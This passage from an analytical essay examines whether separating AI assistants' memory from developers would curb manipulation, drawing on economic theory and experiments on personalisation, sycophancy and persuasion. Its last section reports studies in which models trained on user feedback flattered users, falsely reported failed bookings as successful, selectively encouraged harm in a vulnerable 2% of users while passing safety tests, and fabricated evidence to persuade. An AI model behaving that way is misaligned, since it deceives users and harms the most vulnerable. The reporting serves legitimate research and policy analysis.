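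In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good (worth 1 to her) or bad (worth 0), and she can't tell which until she has used it for a while. A good product never produces bad news, while an ordinary bad one produces it at a steady rate. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults at first, as a game does when it lets new players win. The gloss wears off at rate *ρ*, after which bad news can arrive.

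The user knows that glossy products exist and updates her beliefs correctly from what she sees. Suppose she starts out thinking that a product has an even chance of being good and that half of all bad products are glossy. In the extreme case where gloss never wears off, a long run without bad news raises her estimate to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

The platform charges what the buyer believes the product is worth, so the price rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the platform can spot gloss, it knows from the start that she is paying for something worthless.

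The effect of that knowledge on what the platform offers depends on how long the gloss lasts. When gloss wears off quickly, a bad product earns little before the user finds out, so the platform does better by steering her to a good one, and both gain. When gloss lasts, the platform increases its profits by pushing the glossy product, and the user is worse off. A larger range of products can increase the harm, since the platform is more likely to have something glossy to offer.

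This suggests that the danger with assistants depends on how soon users can tell that advice was bad. Our vegetarian will know by tomorrow whether the restaurant was good, but she may need twenty years to judge a pension. If an assistant keeps praising her bad business plan, she may not learn of its flaws until she runs out of money.

The model gives less support to moving memory than the paper's title might suggest, because the platform learns what is glossy from other people with similar characteristics. It needs to know only roughly what sort of person the user is, and a few facts released by a router might reveal that. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), opens with examples closer to a personal record, such as retailers predicting a pregnancy and companies timing beauty advertisements for "prime vulnerability moments". The model doesn't represent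 knowledge of one person's weak moments, though withholding a user's record would probably help more against manipulation that relies on it.

The result also depends on users not realising what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any offer other than the best-looking product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer profit from its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting data collection, increasing transparency, and supporting new platforms that can credibly commit to different data practices. An outside memory store could help such platforms make that commitment, since a developer can more easily convince users that it isn't exploiting a record it never receives.

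### Lock-in and the price users don't see

When customers face switching costs, sellers set low prices to attract them and high prices once they are stuck. Klemperer (2005) calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*.

In the simplest models, the low prices firms offer to attract customers exactly offset the high prices they charge once those customers are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, point out that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, or even be fiercer. In most models, however, switching costs raise profits and reduce welfare. Klemperer acknowledges that convincing evidence from real markets is scarce.

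These theories are mostly about prices, but a developer can profit from locked-in users without raising its price, for example by having its assistant steer them towards whatever earns it the most. Klemperer notes that the pattern is clearest when a seller can tell new customers from locked-in ones. A shop that charges everyone the same price has to compromise between the two groups. A developer with a memory store can see how much each user would lose by leaving, and its assistant already treats every user differently. Such a developer would profit from being scrupulous with new users and pushier with someone who has three years of notes.

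Moving the memory store away from the developer weakens lock-in only if other assistants can use the notes. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (Burke, 2025) sorts portability rules by whether a profile moves with the user and whether the old company must delete its copy. If the profile moves but the old company keeps a copy, the user can leave more easily, but the company still has information about what might tempt her back.

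The law may also matter less here than it once did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do the work of switching services, which removes the lock-in that this work creates. Users are still held back by context they can't export and by the difficulty of getting other people to move too. For a single person's assistant, the context most likely to stay behind is the profile that the developer has inferred about her.

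Stronger competition could also make assistants more manipulative. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2021) models companies that can make a service more addictive, meaning harder to put down but less satisfying overall. When people's attention is scarce, competing platforms make their services more addictive than a monopolist would, because each is trying to take time from the others. Charging for the service reduces addictiveness, though consumers may still be better off with free services. For assistants, this means portability works best where users can recognise manipulation and leave because of it.

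Forcing companies to share data can backfire in another way. Hagiu and Wright find that an entrant may compete less hard for customers if it expects to receive their data anyway, which leaves the overall effect on consumers unclear. Privacy rules can also reduce competition, because a law that restricts learning from conversations can stop a newcomer from catching up with a developer that has already learned what it needs from millions of them.

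### Rewards for what is easy to measure

A developer can count how many people return tomorrow far more easily than it can find out whether its advice served them well a year later. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the problem with rewarding only what is easy to measure. If schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers may put more effort into the tested skills and less into curiosity and creative thinking, which are harder to measure. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for the other parts that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best even when some of the work can be measured well.

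This supports reducing *A* by weakening the link between the developer's income and what users do in response to the assistant's answers. Payment bans for financial advisers follow the same logic. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that restrictions can substitute for rewards. An employer who can't measure how well someone does the main job can forbid side activities that compete with it. Similarly, a law could forbid an assistant from earning commissions, even if no one can measure how honest its answers are. The analogy is limited because the employer in their model designs the contract to serve her own interests, while a developer's pay comes partly from advertisers, whose interests differ from those of its users.

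Another of their results looks more favourable to structural separation. An employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong rewards for the first group don't draw effort away from the second. On this view, one company could keep memories accurate while another answered questions. That may well improve the memories, just as a factory machine lasts longer if someone other than a piece-rate worker maintains it. But separation does little about manipulation, because helping a user and refraining from manipulating her happen in the same reply, so no law can assign them to different companies.

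*Monetizing Intelligence* finds that a cap on advertising reduces interference with answers but also takes away revenue that can make better service worth providing. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds, by contrast, that higher advertising profits discourage a platform from improving quality. Advertising makes it worthwhile to serve people who would pay little, but to do so the platform has to charge its keenest customers less than it otherwise would, and it gives up more money this way as quality rises. A legislator therefore can't tell from theory alone whether assistants with fewer advertisements would answer questions better or worse.

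Developers can also build the trade-off between revenue and users' benefit into the advertising system. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction that counts both, so that advertisers whose placements would damage an answer pay more or lose the placement. How well this protects users depends on how much weight the platform chooses to give their benefit.

### When training rewards changing the user

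So far, the developer has chosen *m* deliberately. But a system can also learn to influence people because its training rewarded the results of that influence, even if nobody at the company decided it should.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows link a system's decision, the things it affects and its reward. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over something only if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The paper's example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks. If a more emotional user clicks more predictably, the program can increase its reward by making her emotional.

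In such a diagram, memory is an arrow into the decision, giving the system information about the user before it acts. Removing that arrow may make the system less effective, but it leaves the path from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. Everitt and colleagues treat the value of information and the incentive to control as separate concepts, and the remedy they show changes the reward. The system would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions would earn it nothing.

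Training data can undo this remedy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly build such a prediction model from past user data. If those users had already reacted to the program's recommendations, their reactions affect the predictions, and the incentive to influence users can return.

Withholding memory may still make some long-term strategies harder. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommendation program learned to polarise users early on so that later posts catering to their new views would succeed more consistently. An assistant with no record of last week's conversation would find it harder to follow up in this way. The diagrams can't show how much harder because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

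### The case for and against splitting the companies

Economists usually discuss structural separation, or vertical separation when one activity supplies the other, in terms of competition. The main argument for it is that it removes a company's reason to discriminate against rivals that depend on it. Suppose rival assistants have to fetch memories from a store that OpenAI owns. OpenAI could charge them more, answer their requests slowly or change the format just before a rival launches a product. A regulator can forbid all this, but it has to prove that a slow reply was deliberate. An independent store would have less reason to discriminate in the first place, because it has no assistant to favour.

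Companies do this when it is profitable. Klemperer recounts that Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that competitors' blades wouldn't fit, and that Kodak tried to keep independent firms from repairing its photocopiers. Preventing such tactics could help users switch assistants, which would raise *q* in the formula. It would affect manipulation only to the extent that users then left manipulative assistants.

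The main argument against separation is the double mark-up. Suppose 10 million people would use an assistant if it were free, and each extra dollar on the monthly price drives away a million of them. Ignoring costs, a company that owns both the assistant and the memory earns the most by charging $5, which brings in $25 million a month from 5 million users. If it is split into two companies that each have a monopoly, the memory company earns the most by charging the developer $5 per user. The developer adds its own margin and charges $7.50, which leaves 2.5 million users. The memory company earns $12.5 million and the developer $6.25 million, so their combined profit falls to $18.75 million while users pay more.

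Such a fee could also increase manipulation. A developer that pays for each user's memory earns less from each user it keeps, so it loses less when one leaves. If the fee lowered *D* from 20 to 15 in the worked example, *m* would rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

The double mark-up shrinks if several memory companies compete, because each then has to charge close to its costs, but this works only if people can move their memories between companies. A flat annual payment from the developer also avoids the double mark-up, because the developer's cost no longer rises with each user. A law could require either competing companies or flat payments.

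Splitting a company also makes coordination harder. If a developer wants its assistant to remember a user's voice notes, it has to persuade the memory company to store them and agree on a format. If the assistant recommends a cake to someone with a gluten allergy, the developer can blame the memory entry, while the memory company blames how the model used it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does best to make a single person responsible for each task, which is difficult when a remembered fact passes between two companies. A company that runs both can also test changes to memory and the model together, which matters because these products are revised every few months.

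### What the memory company would be paid to do

A separate memory company would have its own incentives, which would depend on who paid it. Economists have written little about this for AI memory, but the theories above apply to the memory company as well as the developer.

If developers paid for each fact they received, the company would earn more by releasing more facts, even though the router is meant to limit what it releases. At one cent per fact, answering the vegetarian's lunch request with ten facts would earn the company ten cents instead of the two cents it would earn by answering with two.

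Charging developers for each user would remove that temptation but make the largest developers the company's most important customers. A developer that brought in half of the company's users could ask for looser rules on what counts as relevant, and the company would find it hard to refuse. Advertising would be worse, since it would recreate the original problem in a company that held even more intimate records. Taking a share of a developer's revenue would let the company profit from any manipulation that raised that revenue, even if the two companies had no owners in common.

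Charging users comes closest to giving the company a reason to protect them. The company would still profit from making it hard for them to leave, and Klemperer's analysis suggests that it would charge little in the first year, then raise prices steeply once the record had grown. Users also cannot expect such a company to offer portability voluntarily. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) studies a narrower problem, the price of keeping text that a model has already processed. It proposes charges that make switching providers cheaper, but notes that a provider has no obvious reason to adopt them, since it would give up part of what it could charge new users.

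In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) suggest letting users choose a memory "hub" that several assistants can read and write to. They would consider treating a developer's insistence on its own memory system as illegal tying (forcing customers who want one product to take another) if such services don't succeed. That would give independent memory stores a chance to find customers, but not a way to cover their costs.

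Fixed funding from a public body or a levy on developers would give the company no reason to release too much, but also little reason to improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages suggests that fixed funding could still be better, because outsiders can easily count the facts the company releases but can't easily tell whether it was right to release them.

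## Experiments that give models personal information

The worked example did not establish *b*, the amount that personal context adds to an assistant's influence. Researchers can estimate *b* by giving a model facts about some people but not others, then comparing how much it influences each group. So far, the difference looks small for political persuasion and larger for sycophancy.

### Persuasion with and without a profile

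For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

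GPT-4 with the personal facts raised the odds of a participant moving towards its side by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%), compared with human opponents who had no such facts. But that figure combines the effects of debating a machine and of the personal facts. The relevant comparison for a memory store is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article called this difference statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that finding after discovering a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but with only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, which is consistent with anything from no benefit to more than double the odds.

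Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's opinion, and the reasons she gave for it, into the prompt.
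- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points of persuasion across all three methods (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects.

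| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gave the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Told it to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Used a model trained to pick persuasive replies, with open models | 2.32 |
| Used the same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Replaced one version of GPT-4o with a later one that had different post-training | 3.50 |

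The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information made the models only about 5% more persuasive, which puts *b* at roughly 0.05. The larger gains came from prompts and post-training, which a developer would still control after losing the memory store. These methods also made the models less accurate. For example, the share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the later GPT-4o than for the earlier one.

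### Why the results differ

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. The two debate and conversation studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the interval in the smaller study is wide enough to include a very small effect. Their designs also differ in ways that could affect the results.

In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered a lot. The models in the British experiments had about seven turns, and some made more than 25 factual claims in a conversation. That many claims will often include one that suits the listener, even if the model has no information about her. A longer conversation also gives her time to reveal her views, which the model could still use under a law that withheld stored memories.

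The kind of information could matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an argument by the psychologists Teeny and Matz that tailoring to age or party won't persuade people who attach little importance to those things. Tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* supports this, with four studies in which ChatGPT wrote effective messages matched to people's psychological traits. However, a profile probably helps more with one-way messages than in conversation, where the model can learn about the person from their replies. Still, an assistant with two years of chats could infer traits that a short demographic survey wouldn't capture.

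Tailoring can backfire. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' advice. It was less persuasive than a plain version when it explained its points through people's work or hobbies, and also when it was warm. When it did both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. In the tailored answers, GPT-5.4 said it was drawing on the person's background, which may have put people off, and a developer could tailor more discreetly.

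Yazan and colleagues also explain why a control group is essential. Lin and colleagues ran three political experiments in which every participant got personalised answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then added a group with unpersonalised answers in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference between personalised and unpersonalised answers.

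In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), by contrast, a test in which models try to influence a client over several turns, models that could read the client's full profile were significantly more persuasive. But another model scored the dialogues, and it may have given higher scores to replies that merely looked well tailored.

### Purchases and longer use

Studies of political persuasion are a poor guide to persuasion in shopping, where a developer has more to gain. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", which most participants did not know.

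| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade readers to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade but hide its intent | 40.7% |

The experiment did not vary what the models knew about each reader, so these differences came from the interface and the chatbot's instructions. Five models from different developers gave similar results. If a seller paid it to, a developer could therefore strongly influence purchases without any stored memories of users. The experiment can't show how much a user profile would have added to that influence.

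*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory closer to that in real products. This Google DeepMind study had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no memory for one group, summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and a profile from a long survey for a third. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but memory made no difference to this. Memory also did not make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a final task.

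Two smaller results point the other way. The group with conversational memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (an effect of 0.17 standard deviations), and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster from day to day. If the second result holds up, an assistant that remembers past conversations leads people to reveal more, which gives it more to remember. However, Akbulut and colleagues treat both results as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

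The longest experiment suggests that short sessions exaggerate how much AI changes people's political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters an assistant to use in daily life. They asked people who already used AI to bring a summary from their old assistant, so many of the new assistants started with some personal context. After four weeks, the assistants in one group began quietly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation.

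Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36. The difference arose largely because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, 40% of the targeted group never had a conversation that mentioned it. A seller's subject would come up more easily, since users often ask assistants what to buy, where to travel or how to manage their money. Because Velez and colleagues did not vary personal context, their result is not direct evidence about *b*.

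### Memory and sycophancy

Personal information has a clearer effect on sycophancy. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, so a model could support a true claim without penalty.

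| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long conversation containing personal material, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long run of science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| The user's profile, then the science and coding questions | +2.42 |

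The controls show that extra text alone doesn't make models more agreeable. The profile raised agreement only when it described the user, and it had the most effect when placed directly before the user's message. Conversation history had a smaller effect, but it raised agreement even when it belonged to someone else.

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average. (This average gives equal weight to messages from users who seemed closed, somewhat open and fully open to disagreement.) Adding the profile raised the rate by about a third, so about three-quarters of the inappropriate agreement would remain without it. The increase was 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

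Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for causes in training. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These preferences were often strongest where agreement was justified. The researchers also trained a small model with grading instructions that rewarded values such as supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when they trained it with instructions that rewarded the opposite values. They had deliberately picked values likely to encourage flattery and trained only one model, so comparing this difference with the 6.97 points can't show whether training or memory matters more.

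*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead of invented profiles. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and the researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault, and counted the replies that didn't even hint at that person's fault.

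| Model | Without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A short profile affected the first three models far more than the conversations it came from did, although it contained no new facts. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information. A developer would still write that instruction if another company held the memory. GPT 5.1's result suggests that a model can receive a user's record without becoming more agreeable, at least on these questions.

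The students also rated political explanations that two of the models wrote with and without access to the students' conversations. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. The conversations came from ordinary use and were mostly about other things. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred political views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

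*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a request along with a short list of memories, ten on average. The median model brought memories into an unrelated subject in 53% of the cases designed to test this, for example by mentioning someone's schooling in a medical answer. In the cases designed to test sycophancy, the median model deferred to a stored belief or self-image 97.8% of the time.

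The researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Their controls are more useful for judging what memory adds. Replacing the memories with unrelated ones cut the intrusions by a factor of two to twelve, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

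### What withholding memories costs the user

*PersistBench* also contains 100 requests that a model can answer well only by using a stored fact, such as a preference or personal constraint. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of the relevant memories in 2% of these requests, and the median model failed in 16.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues then tested filters that serve much the same purpose as the router in the Stanford design. Hannoon and colleagues ran similar tests on seven models, and also tried grouping memories under headings such as "Health" and "Family" without removing any.

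| Method | Intrusion of unrelated memories | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only memories similar in meaning to the request (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Let another language model choose (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | Almost unchanged | 19% → 27% |
| A less strict similarity filter (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | Not compared here | 23.3% → 71.3% |
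| Group memories under flexible headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | Down 8.8 points | 96.5% → about 95% | 23.3% → 20.7% |

The strictest filter prevented most sycophancy by withholding almost everything, including what the user needed. Letting a language model choose which memories to share kept more of the benefit but barely reduced sycophancy, probably because the memories that lead to flattery are often relevant. If a user asks whether to quit her job for her new business, her belief that she is a gifted entrepreneur is on topic. A router that selected only for relevance would withhold her divorce when she asked for a recipe, but it would still pass that belief to the assistant when she asked about quitting.

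A memory company could instead release facts like "vegetarian" and "small freezer" freely but hold back beliefs and self-descriptions unless the user asked for them. Some of this benefit is possible without a separate company. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised prompt telling models to judge each memory's relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as fact struck a better balance than one telling them to ignore memories by default.

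How much people would miss personalisation depends on what they use an assistant for. The 100 *PersistBench* requests that test helpful memory were all written to require memory, so they don't measure how often ordinary requests require it. In the five-day experiment on relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more useful and competent over time, but equally so with and without personal information. Someone with a gluten allergy who asks for recipes every day would presumably notice the loss of personalisation sooner.

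### How large an effect would justify withholding context

If personal context multiplies an assistant's influence by 1 + *b*, withholding it removes this share of the influence:

*b*/(1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.05, removing personal context removes about 5% of the influence. To remove half, *b* would have to be 1, meaning that personal context doubled the influence.

Suppose manipulative offers cost our vegetarian $50 a month, while personalised help is worth $5 a month to her. Withholding her memories benefits her only if it removes more than a tenth of the harm, which requires *b* to be above 0.11. With the average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found, withholding them would save her about $2, so she would be better off keeping the personalisation. In the Meta study, a profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by a third. If it had the same effect on harm from manipulative offers,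 withholding her memories would save her about $12. The dollar amounts are invented, and agreeing with a false claim is not the same as selling something. The saving would also be somewhat larger if the developer attempted less manipulation because it earned less from it, as in the worked example.

The threshold falls when the withheld memory is of little use to her. She needs an assistant to know her diet, but rarely needs it to know that she spends impulsively in busy weeks. If she lost only 50 cents' worth of help a month by withholding the entry about her spending, doing so would be worthwhile with *b* just above 0.01.

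The existing experiments could easily have missed the kind of effect that matters most here. The profiles contained a few facts, a survey or some days of conversation, and the researchers often supplied them ready-made. Most experiments measured opinions or the wording of replies, and few followed participants for long. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of one model's persuasive effect remained, but they measured opinions, not behavior.

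None of these experiments gave a model a record of someone's weak moments and let it time an offer to match those moments. An experiment that did would measure *b* for manipulation itself. Researchers could give one group an assistant with no memories, a second group an assistant with a full record, and a third group an assistant with the same record minus the entries about weaknesses, then count the purchases that people regretted months later. Many more regretted purchases in the second group than in the third would support withholding those entries while leaving the rest of the record available.

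## Experiments that train models on user approval

A model can learn to manipulate people without lasting memories of any of them. In several experiments, models learned to flatter, lie and encourage harmful habits because simulated users rewarded them for it. A developer that lost access to user memories could still train a model this way if it kept users' ratings and conversations.

### From a heart emoji to a different model

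*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of this training for the Meta AI chatbot, a live product. Users can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to the chatbot's replies.

1. The researchers collected a million examples from real use. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's request, the reply, and whether the user gave it a heart.
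2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart.
3. The chatbot's model wrote several replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and the researchers chose how much each score counted.
4. Meta gave the resulting models to randomly chosen users and counted the hearts.

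The third step changes the model for everyone, including people who have never rated a reply. The reward model received only the current conversation, so the method needs no lasting record of any user.

Giving hearts a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase meant only 28 more per 100,000 replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models became more cheerful, but their helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one.

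The heavily trained model also began saying goodbye unprompted, because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Approval and engagement are therefore different goals, and training for one can reduce the other. Han and colleagues point out that a developer could instead reward replies that keep a conversation going or bring the user back the next day.

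Rewarding longer conversations could encourage worse behavior than needless goodbyes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had often exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. It found that conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. A reward model trained to predict conversation length would give romantic messages high scores, even if people who flirt with chatbots would have kept talking anyway.

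Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens when replies that agree with the user's stated belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. Then

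odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e<sup>gap/β</sup>

where the gap is the difference between the two rewards, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and both the gap and β are 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the model now agrees 64% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Shapira and colleagues' remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop sycophancy from increasing.

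### Finding the users who can be influenced

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, who wanted therapy-style support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or answers to political questions.

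The model behaved well in almost all cases at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. When a booking failed, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

In those first tests, every user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished them using background text supplied with each conversation, which might describe one person as easily convinced and another as independent. The model still targeted users when the text no longer described anyone as gullible.

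That background text works much like a few entries from a memory store, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could target people equally well without stored memories. But a user can give the model a similar clue in conversation, for instance by writing "you're the only one I can ask".

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety training data, as much as 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could wrongly convince a developer that the problem was fixed. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

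The simulated users are the main weakness of this study, since the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The result with 2% of users open to influence makes this less of a problem, because it requires only a small minority of real users to reward such replies. Average scores also seem to be a poor way to look for manipulation, since the model trained in that setting did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

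### When the model can't see who wants flattery

Separation might prevent this targeting by hiding users' traits from the model during training. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns when it can't see what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the share of such users varied from 0 to 50%. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

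Before training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share of users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters from this effect. The rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't.

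The researchers also trained versions that were told what each user wanted. These versions sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault, and became stricter with other users. At-fault posters who asked for honesty saw a rise of only about 3 points.

Hiding users' traits during training therefore protects the people most open to flattery from its strongest form, but exposes everyone to a weaker form, including people who want candour. That may be a good trade-off if the worst harm falls on a vulnerable few. The evidence comes from one small model, simulated users and questions about personal conflicts, so the sizes of these effects could be quite different in a commercial assistant.

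*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a training method that links users' long-term profiles to their preferences about individual replies. This could teach a model that one person wants brief answers, or that another gives high ratings when praised. Separation would disrupt this method more than training on heart reactions, because the developer would have to rebuild the profiles from its own chat logs.

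### Training to sell and persuade

Later experiments trained models on commercial or persuasive success instead of user approval. El and Zou, whose sales simulations were described earlier, also trained small models to win votes and social media engagement. Each model wrote its messages for a general audience of 20 simulated people and had no record of any individual.

Most kinds of misconduct increased, though often from low levels. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same method reduced Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. El and Zou also showed Llama's pitches from before and after training to real people, who preferred the later ones in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. A developer can therefore use simulated customers to learn what appeals to real ones.

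In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they trained models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The reward depended almost entirely on how far a simulated juror moved towards a conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify.

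When the juror was hard to persuade, the models went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. They also invented more claims in nutrition advice and house sales, which had not been part of their training. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with persuading the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few examples of honest persuasion and penalties for misconduct. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

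*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result in bargaining. Models trained only to increase their own gains became more deceptive, though they were not directly rewarded for deception.

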